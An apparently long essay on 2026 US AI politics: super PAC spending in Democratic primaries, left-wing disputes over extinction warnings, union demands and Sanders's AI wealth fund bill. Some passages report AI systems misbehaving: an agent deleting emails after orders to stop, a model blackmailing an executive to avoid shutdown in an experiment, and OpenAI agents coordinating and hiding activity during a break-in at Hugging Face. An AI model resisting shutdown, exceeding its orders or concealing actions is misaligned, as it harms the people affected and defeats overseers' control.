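Three weeks before Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill, a candidate who wanted a national data center moratorium lost a Democratic House primary in North Carolina by about 1,200 votes. Sanders had campaigned for the candidate. A super PAC with ties to Anthropic and the AI safety movement had spent more than $1.6 million supporting the winner, who did not want a national moratorium. The losing candidate said that "the AI lobby" had bought the seat.

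### The two spending networks

Leading the Future, the first large super PAC for AI companies and their investors, began in August 2025. According to Citation Needed, which tracks political spending by technology interests, Leading the Future copied the crypto industry's Fairshake network and shares a strategist with it. Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to help friendly candidates in both parties and punish critics. Leading the Future works through Think Big, which spends on Democrats, and American Mission, which spends on Republicans. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, wants Congress to preempt state AI laws.

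*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) put the network's initial funding at more than $100 million. The network's 2025 filing with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, showed $50.3 million. The news site NOTUS reported that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Everyone else therefore gave about $300,000 in total. By November 2026, Andreessen and Horowitz had each given $25 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026).

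Former congressmen Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded Public First Action as a counterweight. The nonprofit favors stricter rules for AI companies and has three super PACs, including Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reports that Anthropic gave the nonprofit $40 million in 2026. In June, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the group said it had raised a quarter of that total in the previous ten days.

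Sledge (2026) analyzed FEC records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* and found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries in both parties. They spent almost equal amounts on the Democratic side. Jobs and Democracy spent $18.49 million up to December 1 (Transformer, *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, 2026), and its rival spent $18.79 million (Transformer, *Think Big*, 2026). Both figures include some spending on the general election.

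It is not quite accurate to call Jobs and Democracy's money Anthropic's, as opponents often do. Anthropic stipulated that Public First Action could not use its gifts on elections, as Sledge notes. By the end of September the nonprofit had passed $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, about three-quarters of everything the committee had raised. That money must have come from other donors, whom the law does not require the nonprofit to name. But Anthropic's gifts could pay for the nonprofit's staff and issue campaigns, which left more of the other donations for elections.

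Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* called this ironic for a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Donors who gave directly to the super PACs, and whose names are therefore public, included Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave the most, at $500,000. Cohen told Transformer that using a nonprofit to keep donors anonymous "seems pretty standard."

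### Foushee and Allam in North Carolina

Nida Allam, a Durham county commissioner, challenged Representative Valerie Foushee from the left in North Carolina's 4th district. Sanders endorsed Allam and promoted a data center moratorium at a rally with her. Allam also campaigned against a proposed AI data center in Apex. Foushee opposed the project too, but thought local leaders should make such decisions, according to NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left*. After winning, Foushee named AI regulation, Medicare for All and a Green New Deal among her priorities.

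Foushee co-chaired the House Democrats' new commission on AI, which made her a useful ally to a group that wanted federal AI rules. Eleven advocacy groups had criticized the commission in a January letter that Axios obtained, saying its leaders had deep ties to Big Tech.

Jobs and Democracy spent $1.62 million on Foushee. Transformer's tracker dates nearly all of it to February 19 through 23, less than two weeks before the March 3 primary. Her campaign had reported raising about $550,000 by February 11. The tracker shows no spending in the district by Leading the Future's committees, so Public First was not responding to an attack from them.

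Allam attacked the funding in her last advertisement, saying that the company behind Foushee's ads had "powered Trump's attacks on Iran," a reference to reports that the US military had used Claude there. The charge simplified Anthropic's relations with the administration, since by early April the company was fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply chain risk. Allam also predicted "nearly $2 million" in AI-funded ads for Foushee (The Intercept, 2026), somewhat more than the filings show.

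Allam refused help from corporate-funded super PACs, but wealthy outside groups also supported her. The day before the vote, News From The States counted almost $4.5 million in outside spending, 53% of it for Foushee and 47% for Allam. American Priorities, which opposes pro-Israel groups and has ties to supporters of Zohran Mamdani, had spent about $1.1 million on Allam. Excluding spending by the AI committee Jobs and Democracy, outside groups spent nearly three times as much on Allam as on Foushee. However, some of Allam's money arrived after the committee's purchases, and her backers might have spent less if they had not needed to respond.

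### Wiener and Chakrabarti in San Francisco

Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and one of the American politicians most closely associated with the issue of catastrophic AI risk, ran for the House seat that Nancy Pelosi was leaving. His opponents included Saikat Chakrabarti, a technology entrepreneur and former chief of staff to Ocasio-Cortez. Understanding AI presented the contest as another case where safety advocates and the Sanders wing of the party might want different candidates. Transformer wrote in early April that primaries in North Carolina and California had set safety advocates against progressives who gave existential risk little weight.

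Chakrabarti was eliminated in June in California's primary, in which candidates from all parties compete and the top two advance to November. Wiener then faced Connie Chan, a progressive member of the city's Board of Supervisors who had labor support and Pelosi's endorsement. Chan conceded the day after the November election. KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race* reported that Wiener then led 55% to 44%, with about 57% of the vote counted.

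This race is a poor example of AI money beating the left. Transformer's tracker lists no spending on Wiener by Jobs and Democracy, although Gage counts him among the candidates Public First backed. Both could be true if Public First endorsed him without paying for advertising. Wiener had also spent years on housing and LGBTQ+ rights in the state legislature, so San Franciscans had many reasons unrelated to AI to vote for or against him. Pelosi had opposed SB 1047, but KTVU's account of why she endorsed Chan mentions health care, education and labor.

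Wiener, like his opponents, used populist language. In his victory statement, printed in the Los Angeles Times article *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026), he said that people and "not massive corporations" should decide what works for the country, "including on AI."

### Bores in New York

Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman and former employee of the data company Palantir, wrote the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish information about their safety protocols and disclose safety breaches. In late 2025 he entered a crowded Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat, and Leading the Future chose him as its first target. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* judged that the attack had backfired by helping a candidate who had been far from the lead. Bores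 told Semafor that he appreciated the group's being "so direct."

The attacks continued for half a year. Think Big reported its first purchase against him on December 10 and eventually spent $8.16 million. Jobs and Democracy spent $15.03 million supporting him, more than four-fifths of the $18.49 million it spent for or against all candidates. Other groups that wanted stricter AI rules also supported him, and Rogelberg put the combined support at $19 million. Sledge's lower figure of $21.3 million for both sides covers only the two networks, whose entries in Transformer's tracker add up to $23.2 million.

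Bores lost on June 23 to Micah Lasher, a fellow state legislator, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had been the favorite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had backed him with $10 million. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either. He then promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores.

The final totals suggest that Bores lost despite an advantage of more than two to one in AI money, but Public First's spending did not give him that advantage for most of the campaign. The FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) shows that Jobs and Democracy had spent $3.9 million supporting him by June 9. Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* reports that Leading the Future had spent $5.7 million against him by about the same date. About $11 million of Jobs and Democracy's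 support therefore came in the last two weeks, after voters had seen months of attacks. Late advertising can work, but it has less time to change an established impression.

Bores is also hard to classify as a left-wing candidate. The New Republic blamed an AI super PAC for his defeat but called his law "comparatively weak." One reader replying to Transformer's essay on AI populism said that progressives they knew had liked Bores while OpenAI's side was attacking him, but became neutral once Anthropic's side was paying for his ads.

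### Whether the money decided the results

North Carolina is the race that AI money most likely decided. If about 600 of Foushee's voters had chosen Allam, Allam would have won. Jobs and Democracy's $1.62 million would therefore have been decisive even if it changed only one vote for every $2,700 spent. But in a race this close, many other things could have changed the result. Foushee also had $600,000 in help from Article One, a PAC with no link to AI, and the governor's endorsement. The candidates disagreed about Israel and about Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which Foushee wanted to defund. According to Michigan Public's *Nida Allam concedes to Valerie Foushee in closely-watched primary* (2026), Allam also repeatedly criticized Foushee for having taken money from pro-Israel groups.

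Foushee and Allam first ran against each other in 2022. N.C. Policy Watch reported that the super PAC of AIPAC, the largest pro-Israel lobbying group, spent $2.1 million supporting Foushee that year. A committee backed by Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto billionaire who was then a leading donor to effective altruism, also supported her. She beat Allam by a far larger margin than in 2026, although the sums of outside money were similar. The comparison is imperfect because the 2022 seat was open and six other candidates were running.

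The networks' overall records are weak evidence that their spending affected the results, because a committee could have compiled a similar record by endorsing sitting members of Congress and spending nothing. When CNBC reviewed the records, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries and only one, Jesse Jackson Jr. of Illinois, had lost. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that AI committees mostly support incumbents, who usually win anyway.

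Researchers could learn more from polls taken just before and after a sudden ad purchase, such as the $1.6 million spent in five days for Foushee, especially by comparing voters who saw the ads with similar voters who did not. The three races lack such data, but they do show that a large budget doesn't guarantee a win, since Bores had one and lost. They provide very little evidence on whether supporting a moratorium gains or loses votes, because Allam combined her support with an attack on Anthropic's role in a war, and voters could not accept one and reject the other.

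Kovacevich suggested that the committees were also trying to influence other politicians. Leading the Future wanted to show that it would target anyone who regulated AI without the industry's input, while Public First wanted to show that it would support them. A legislator in another state could draw either lesson from Bores's race, since opponents spent millions of dollars attacking him and supporters spent even more helping him. The winner had kept his distance from both sides.

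### The charge of "coziness"

Many people on the left saw the two networks as versions of the same thing. The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* described three interests that had repeatedly aligned to help centrists defeat left-wing challengers. It noted that their ads rarely mentioned crypto, AI or Israel. Leading the Future's committee, for example, spent more than $1.1 million on Melissa Bean, a former investment banker who beat Junaid Ahmed, the candidate of the left-wing group Justice Democrats, in an Illinois primary. It also supported Representative Ritchie Torres of New York against a progressive challenger.

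Public First's Democratic committee reported spending in support of only five candidates, and most of its money went to Bores. Foushee's race is therefore the main evidence against the committee, rather than part of a pattern. The race is still striking because a company that sells AI had given millions to a nonprofit whose super PAC then worked against one of the few candidates who wanted to stop the construction of AI data centers.

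About a month after that primary, Transformer quoted Sanders's adviser Faiz Shakir complaining about the "coziness" of traditional safety groups. His complaint was reasonable about Public First, which wanted binding rules for AI companies but did not campaign for a pause. Anthropic's chief executive, who had personally given $1 million to the network, called a pause infeasible and undesirable that November. The complaint is less fair to safety advocates in general. PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted to halt the development of advanced AI, while Sanders's bill would have let companies keep training models in their existing data centers.

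Public First Action answered the broader suspicion in populist terms. Its spokesman, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, told The New Republic that the debate was too important to "let a few billionaires decide the future of AI." The group itself depended on large gifts, so this defense could persuade only people who thought its donors had different aims from Leading the Future's donors. Its support for Bores, whose law applied to Anthropic as well as OpenAI, suggests that their aims did differ.

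Safety advocates could also defend choosing Foushee. She was a sitting member who wanted to regulate AI and helped lead her party's work on it. Many of them thought a construction ban would do little to prevent loss of control, so they had no strong reason to prefer Allam. But their argument had to rest on Foushee's influence in the House rather than her electability, because the district was so Democratic that either woman would almost certainly have won in November.

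If Public First's money changed the result, it kept a friendly legislator in office, and Allam was largely right that it decided who held the seat. If Foushee would have won anyway, the left's accusation was exaggerated, but Public First angered a potential ally for almost no benefit. The reader who replied to Transformer thought progressives who followed AI politics would be "skeptical of Anthropic forever." The reader wanted Anthropic to match OpenAI's side dollar for dollar, to cancel out its influence, without picking winners of its own. Under that rule, Public First would have stayed out of North Carolina and spent about half as much on Bores.

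Some people in the safety community had considered supporting the left directly. The online thread *Neil Rathi* began with news that Sanders had discussed METR's research at a town hall. One participant asked whether effective altruists and safety advocates were trying to elect him and his allies at all, thinking this might be easier than converting an average politician. A commenter called Bores the best candidate to donate to because he had already passed a safety law. Donors who reasoned this way would judge candidates by their record on catastrophic risk, and they had little faith in the moratorium that Allam offered.

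### Calls to refuse the money

Around the beginning of April, Ocasio-Cortez asked Democrats to reject donations from the AI industry. Greg Casar, the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, later urged them to refuse money from AI billionaires. A candidate who agreed could return a check from Brockman or an Anthropic researcher, but could not stop a super PAC from buying ads, because the law treats that spending as independent of the campaign. Jobs and Democracy could have run the same ads for Foushee even if she had taken such a pledge, though she could have publicly asked it to stop.

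The campaign tried to make the money embarrassing, as progressives had done with AIPAC's. In March, Chris Cooper, a political scientist in North Carolina, told NOTUS that AI money did not yet carry the same stigma among progressive Democrats. In September, *The New York Times* obtained an internal message in which Brockman said that he and his wife had no plans to give Leading the Future more money. He complained that it had become "so much of a distraction for people here." Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* quotes Casar's response that "the pressure is working." Brockman's message suggests that the pressure reached him partly through OpenAI's staff.

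Groups that want less money in politics disagreed about whether to treat the two networks alike. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) grouped OpenAI, Anthropic and the investors together as "Big AI" and counted more than $180 million in their gifts to political groups before the midterms. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action, which tracks Leading the Future's spending, told The New Republic that he wished none of these committees existed but that, as long as they did, he preferred that some of the money support regulation.

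In spring 2026 Sanders introduced the Abolish Super PACs Act and used the press conference to warn about the growing influence of AI committees, Axios reported. Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, co-sponsored Sanders's bill in the House. Court decisions since 2010 have protected unlimited independent spending on elections, so the Supreme Court might well strike down such a law if Congress passed it. A ban would also have blocked some of the spending that helped the left, including much of the $2 million that outside groups spent supporting Allam.

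## Spring and summer 2026: The left disputes the extinction warning

On April 29, 2026, Sanders held a public discussion at the US Capitol on whether AI could wipe out humanity. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who cofounded the Future of Life Institute, took part, as did David Krueger, a University of Montreal researcher who had helped organize the March protest in San Francisco. Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, joined from China. Critics in Washington attacked Sanders for inviting the Chinese guests, while some of his usual allies on the left objected to the subject itself.

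### The Capitol panel

According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Sanders began with lost jobs, young people's mental health, privacy and elections. He then said losing control of AI could be more frightening than any of these, and that the richest people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes." He asked whether Hinton had exaggerated the risk of extinction. Tegmark and Krueger thought Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% was too low, and Krueger put the risk above 50% if governments did nothing.

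Krueger worried less about losing control of chatbots than of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks without supervision. An agent can't finish its task if somebody switches it off, so one with slightly wrong goals would have a reason to resist. He added that researchers cannot check whether they have aligned a system. When he asked specialists at a workshop whether any of them thought they had solved that problem, nobody raised a hand.

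The panel's examples were weaker than its theory. A researcher at Meta had asked an agent to tidy an inbox, and it kept deleting emails after several orders to stop. Krueger himself called this a low-stakes case. Tegmark described an experiment in which a model learned that an executive was about to shut it down, found evidence of his affair in the company's email and threatened to tell his wife. But the experimenters had invented the affair and left the evidence where the model would find it. The experiment shows that a model may choose blackmail in such a situation, but it did not measure how often a system in ordinary use would try it.

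Zeng agreed that nobody knew how to keep a superintelligence safe. He also said that today's AI processes information without understanding it, and that companies want the public to believe otherwise. He thought this misunderstanding could cause a catastrophe even without superintelligence, because people cannot predict when or how such systems will hurt them. Xue blamed the weak international response on uncertainty about the risks, slow governments and rivalry between countries. He proposed that American and Chinese scientists develop safety standards together, and warned against a world where a few countries and companies have the most powerful tools and everyone else has nothing. Tegmark wanted governments to treat AI companies like drug makers or even sandwich shops, which have to meet safety standards before they sell anything.

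Fox News accused Sanders of "cozying up" to Chinese officials. *The Washington Post* ran an editorial headlined "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous," and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. Krueger was delighted with the event. He wrote afterwards that Sanders had become the most outspoken advocate on the issue, and he hoped this would influence people on the left who still thought AI was all hype. He also had not given up on Trump, whom he saw as another populist from outside the political establishment.

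Some of the people Krueger hoped to influence answered within a week. Emily Bender, who co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, and Alex Hanna, research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, played clips from the panel on their podcast. In the episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), their guest Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher at Northeastern University, spoke of Sanders's "descent into doomerism." She praised his record on labor and said she had asked around Washington what had happened to him.

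### Whether the warning is an advertisement

In *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI*, a July article in The Nation, the technology critic Paris Marx (2026) argued that Sanders had accepted the AI industry's own marketing. AI companies say their technology will transform society, destroy vast numbers of jobs and perhaps turn on humanity. Marx argued that all of these claims exaggerate what the products can do and distract people from the harm they are already doing. Marx also criticized a March video in which Sanders interviewed Claude about privacy and his proposed moratorium. The criticism was fair, because a chatbot's answers tend to follow the direction of the questions, so Claude's agreement with Sanders was no evidence that he was right.

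Marx thought Ocasio-Cortez listened to better experts. She had warned about a financial bubble and about "AI psychosis," or delusions linked to heavy chatbot use. But the moratorium bill she sponsored with Sanders also quotes the extinction warnings.

Matthew Scherer, a fellow at the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, added a tactical objection in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*. He argued that politicians who accept that AI is about to transform the world can only debate how to manage the change, which suits AI companies.

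Sanders repeated the extinction warnings and concluded that the law should stop the work. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that by September he wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence, and noted that companies were releasing models they admitted they might not be able to control. The industry has spent heavily on electing opponents of tighter regulation, as The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders’s New, Necessary, Bold Act* noted. This suggests that the warnings are not simply good advertising, since companies would then be pleased to have a senator repeat them.

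That spending is good evidence that companies do not want Congress to act on the warnings, but it doesn't prove that executives believe them. As long as no ban was likely to pass, a company could hope both that investors would believe in an all-powerful machine and that legislators would do nothing about it. In Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, said that people new to the subject hear executives say their technology might destroy the world, watch them build it anyway, and decide that they are either psychopaths or insincere. Competition, which Lovely had stressed in 2024, is another possible reason that executives keep building it.

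The advertising argument also does little to explain extinction warnings from people with nothing to sell. Zeng accuses the companies of overselling AI but still wants to stop superintelligence. In Jacobin, Leigh Phillips warned the left against demonizing the industry's whistleblowers as "tech bros."

The argument is stronger for dangers that a company can offer to fix. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI argued that developers must build automated defenses fast enough to stop attacks by increasingly capable AI. An essay in Common Dreams, which otherwise takes the warnings very seriously, objected that the companies building more powerful offensive systems were asking the public to trust them to build the defenses too. A warning about AI hackers can help sell security software, but it's harder to see what a company could sell to a customer who believes nobody will be able to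 control its next model.

Maréchal distrusted the safety movement's money as much as the companies' words. She thought the idea that "the enemy of my enemy is my friend" was drawing progressives into an alliance with effective altruists, and that money for congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks made the idea more attractive. After the Foushee race, it was reasonable to worry about whose candidates the money would help. But the funding does not show that the extinction warning is false, because a rich donor can pay people to publicize a real danger. In November, the podcast's hosts, Bender and Hanna (2026), were still writing about "AI safety" grifters in *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast*.

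### Overhyped machines and the bubble

Scherer made the fullest case that AI is overhyped. Like Bender and her co-authors in 2021, he said large language models produce text without understanding it, and he thinks they will always make errors. He said agents are only language models that companies have linked together or connected to other software, and that they often repeat and amplify mistakes. He thinks systems this unreliable pose no serious risk of mass unemployment or extinction.

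He also offered economic evidence. Most companies that had bought generative AI saw no return on it, and productivity across the economy had not measurably risen. In a 2025 study, programmers who used AI took 19% longer, although they thought it had made them faster by about the same margin. Some companies had probably planned to cut staff anyway and blamed the layoffs on AI, a practice called "AI-washing."

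The programming study is good evidence against trusting users' impressions, but it tested tools from early 2025, which companies have since replaced. Bender and Hanna made a better objection to claims of rapid progress. Hanna discussed the coding test SWE-bench. Claude 2 had solved about 2% of its problems in late 2023, and Claude Mythos Preview solved 93.9% in 2026. She doubted that such scores measure real work, and a listener pointed out that models may have seen the problems during training. OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion in February, after its audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems and that many of the test cases it checked were faulty.

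Hanna was less careful about Krueger's statement that leading companies use AI to write almost all of their code, which she called "bullshit." A month later, Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. That figure is self-reported and does not show how much planning or correcting people had to do. But Anthropic's engineers were apparently using Claude heavily, which is hard to explain if it mainly slows programmers down.

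Marx's article appeared days before news of the Hugging Face break-in. According to Jacobin, the break-in involved about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but worked together and tried to hide what they were doing. Because this was an attack on a real company, objections to benchmarks do not apply to it in the same way.

The break-in also suggests that AI systems too unreliable to handle a bank's payments can still be dangerous, because errors may hardly matter to an attacker that can keep trying. If an agent had a one in 200 chance of entering a network, and 1,200 such agents each made one independent attempt, six would get in on average. The chance that all of them would fail is roughly a quarter of one percent.

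These points weaken Scherer's inference that AI is safe because it is unreliable, though they don't show that superintelligence is near. Zeng's position weakens it too, since Zeng also denies that AI understands anything. Transformer, whose main funder also supports safety groups, compares the left's repeated claim that AI "just" predicts the next word to the old conservative argument that carbon dioxide is too small a part of the atmosphere to warm it. Both arguments use a partly accurate description of how something works in place of evidence about its effects. The magazine n+1 predicted in fall 2025 that AI's progress, already slowing, would stall. A few weeks later, companies released three much more capable models.

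Left-wing distrust has understandable causes. Matt Bruenig, a socialist policy writer who does not share the "autocomplete" view, told Transformer that technology companies had lost credibility by spending years on cryptocurrencies with no productive use. Hayward thought much of the cultural left's sneering came from fear for its own jobs, though he conceded that the skeptics might be right.

Scherer's warning about a bubble does not depend on his low opinion of the technology. The eight most valuable US companies, all heavily invested in AI, make up nearly 40% of the S&P 500's value. He expected large technology companies to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, much of it borrowed, up from $410 billion the year before. Many data center loans come due within a few years. If AI takes 15 years instead of five to transform the economy, the borrowers could still default, and workers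 whose retirement savings are in the stock market or private credit would lose money.

A crash and loss of control are therefore separate dangers, and a country could suffer both. Transformer wrote that a crash was possible but unlikely to stop AI development, much as the internet continued to grow after the crash of 2000. A crash would probably leave less money for training the largest models, which might delay superintelligence. A safety advocate could welcome the delay, but the crash would be unplanned and costly for everyone else, and it would leave no law in place when investment recovered.

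### Authoritarian government and present harm

When Bender asked Maréchal for the most important issues facing humanity, Maréchal named the technology industry's takeover of the US government and its dismantling of liberal democracy, followed by immigration raids and the war with Iran. Marx's list included chatbots that isolate people or encourage suicide, sexual deepfakes and damage to public information. Both lists are versions of the distraction argument, which experiments with individual readers had mostly not supported. In 2026 the critics also disputed who was responsible for the danger.

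Maréchal complained that the panel had blamed AI itself and left out the people who build, deploy and profit from it. She rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons because those weapons exist and people decide when to use them. She is right that somebody chooses to build each AI system and connect it to the outside world, but people cannot always take back what they choose to release. For example, an engineer who releases a self-spreading computer virus is responsible for it even if she cannot stop it afterwards.

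Bender's more practical objection was that nuclear treaties contain promises about what governments will do, while an AI treaty would also need governments to control private companies. This makes an AI treaty harder but not impossible, since the Chemical Weapons Convention already requires its members to control their chemical industries and admit inspectors to private plants.

The best reply from the left accepts most of the critics' concerns. The writer in Common Dreams, a veteran of antiwar and antiracist campaigns, had once considered AI less urgent than war, climate change or authoritarianism, but now called it an "accelerant" of all three. It gives governments better surveillance, employers more power over workers and armies new ways to automate killing. The writer was persuaded by the summer's break-ins, in which AI systems used unexpected methods to pursue the objectives people had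 given them. The systems did not have to be conscious or evil to do this.

The writer also worried about AI that obeys a dictator or a profit-seeking company, and about deliberate misuse. Scientists had used AI to design complete viruses, 16 of which worked. These viruses infect only bacteria and might help treat resistant infections, but the writer feared that similar methods could help someone make a biological weapon.

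The remedies would suit both kinds of critic fairly well. Companies would need a license and an independent safety evaluation to train the largest models. They would also have to report serious incidents, admit inspectors and accept legal liability for preventable harm. The writer also wanted a moratorium, but only on new facilities and chips meant for training the largest models, so that hospitals and universities could keep building. This ban would be narrower than the one in the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill but harder to enforce, because a company could build a data center to serve customers and later use its chips for training. Inspectors would have to monitor the computing as well as the building permits.

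The panel had said less about political power. A reader of the transcript commented on Pekingnology that nobody had raised the risk of rulers using AI to create a permanent authoritarian class, although two of the guests came from a country whose government controls the output of its AI. Xue's remark about a few countries and companies having all the power came closest.

Others on the left linked the extinction warning to labor. Common Dreams' *Naomi Klein, Bernie Sanders, and Ro Khanna Roundtable Explores Future of AI* quotes Klein, who wrote *The Shock Doctrine*, saying that executives racing toward superintelligence "want to be free from their workers." If she is right, workers have a reason to oppose superintelligence even if they have never thought about extinction. Phillips wanted unions and government regulation to work as a "pincer movement" against AI's dangers. Sanders made his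 own case in *Bernie Sanders on Why Superintelligent AI Is an Existential Threat*, published in In These Times, a magazine that covers the labor movement.

Left-wing publications were divided. The Nation published Marx's criticism, but it had also published *As AI Breathes Down Our Necks, It’s Time for a Luddite Renaissance*, in which Nichols called Sanders's argument for a moratorium "reasoned." Jacobin's *Bernie and AOC Pump the Brakes on Artificial Intelligence* presented the pair's warning about AI as a continuation of their usual warning that a few wealthy people accumulate power at everyone else's expense. Marx, too, called a moratorium on data centers "essential," and the critics mainly objected to Sanders's reasons for it.

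### What unions ask for

Maréchal had gone to a press conference that Sanders held in the spring with leaders of unions for nurses, teachers, flight attendants and auto workers. The labor leaders impressed her, and she thought Sanders was "really on point" about the threat to workers, apart from a few references to extinction in his opening remarks.

Unions' basic demand is a say in how employers use AI, as the labor researcher Sophie Song explained in the newsletter of Bender and Hanna's podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. In its October 2025 AI principles, the AFL-CIO asked for stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, copyright protection, training, and a role for workers in developing the technology.

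Individual unions concentrate on their members' jobs. SAG-AFTRA's 2023 contract includes rules on digital replicas, and the union also supports the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that would give everyone rights over copies of their voice and likeness. The Teamsters want laws requiring a trained human operator in heavy self-driving trucks. California's legislature passed such bills in 2023 and 2024, but Newsom vetoed both.

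Brian Merchant explained the reasoning behind these demands to Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment in *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026). Merchant, who has collected accounts from hundreds of workers affected by AI, argued that the important question is what managers can do with the technology, whether or not it can replace anyone. An employer can pay a translator less by turning the job into correcting machine output, or discourage a union drive by hinting that AI could take over. The English textile workers known as Luddites faced something similar. They smashed wide frames that were not especially advanced and made stockings that fell apart sooner, but the frames let factory owners hire less skilled workers.

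Merchant proposes more unions and better contracts. He cites the PEN Guild, which represents journalists at Politico. Its contract requires management to give notice of any use of AI that would seriously affect the journalists' work, and to discuss it. Merchant said that management had broken this rule, but that the union at least had a formal way to fight back.

This helps explain his earlier remark that Sanders's talk of extinction alienated some on the labor left. When a union accuses an employer of using a mediocre program as an excuse to cut wages, its case is weaker if its most famous ally says the program's successors could take over the planet. Scherer likewise thinks fear of replacement helps companies bully workers into accepting lower pay. A union leader therefore has a reason to play down what AI can do, even if she privately finds Hinton convincing.

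None of the demands described here is for a pause, and companies could meet all of them while training more capable models. The World Socialist Web Site treated Shuler's and Weingarten's presence at the Pro-Human Assembly in September as part of a new alliance with the far right. But they did not commit their unions to Bannon's politics or to the treaty Sanders proposed by appearing there. That month the writer in Common Dreams was still urging unions to make democratic control of AI a central demand.

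### The AI Now Institute and the moratorium

The AI Now Institute supports a national halt to data center construction without relying on the extinction warning. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the institute in 2017 to study AI's social effects, and it belongs to the AI ethics tradition. Its *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* calls the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill a "strong example" of what the institute wants.

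The institute argues that a national halt would prevent harms that cross local borders. A data center in one town can raise electricity bills for everyone served by the same utility. After opposition to a project in Memphis, the developer moved it across the state line to Mississippi, where it affected the same people's air and water. The institute also cites a call by Indigenous groups for a three-year moratorium on tribal lands.

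The AI Now Institute wants the halt to last long enough for states, local governments and utility commissions to protect residents, a narrower condition than those in the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill. If every state made developers pay for their own power and water, the institute's stated reasons for a moratorium would largely no longer apply, and companies could immediately start building computers for more powerful models.

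The institute also wants any federal law on data centers to let states and towns set stricter rules. Safety advocates have fought for the same principle, but the institute's proposed wording mostly protects local decisions on land, water, environmental review and utilities. It might not protect a law such as California's SB 53, which regulates AI developers wherever their data centers are.

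## June 2026: The proposal for public ownership of AI companies

In "The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies," a June 1, 2026 op-ed for *The New York Times*, Sanders proposed giving the public half of the companies' stock. Unlike a moratorium on data centers, this would change who owned the companies. He argued that they had built their models from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without asking or paying anyone. He also repeated his fear that AI smarter than people could act independently, "with potentially catastrophic consequences."

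Bernie Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18. A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of government-owned investments, like those in which Norway and Alaska keep their oil money. The bill had no cosponsors, and Munis (2026), in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*, thought it unlikely to become law. Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026) found three reasons for the plan in the op-ed: to compensate people for the material in the models, to give the government votes in the companies, and to give the public an income. The votes matter most to people worried about loss of control over AI.

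### Which companies would pay, and how

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, applies to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. This revenue includes income from running AI data centers, making chips and other hardware for them, and building partly or fully autonomous robots that use AI. It also includes income from developing or selling models trained with at least 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. A maker of warehouse robots could therefore owe half its stock without ever training a large model, so the bill's scope fits concerns about automation better than fears of superintelligence.

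Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off their AI business, and only that business would pay. Google, for example, would have to separate its AI models and data centers from YouTube. Ninety days is very little time to divide companies this large, especially when most of their products use AI.

Companies would pay the tax in new shares. Suppose a company has 100 million shares and is worth $200 billion, or $2,000 a share. It would issue another 100 million shares and give them to the Treasury. No cash would enter or leave the company, so it would still be worth $200 billion, but each share would now be worth $1,000. An investor who had owned 10% would own 5%. The whole cost would fall on existing shareholders, including employees and retirement savers.

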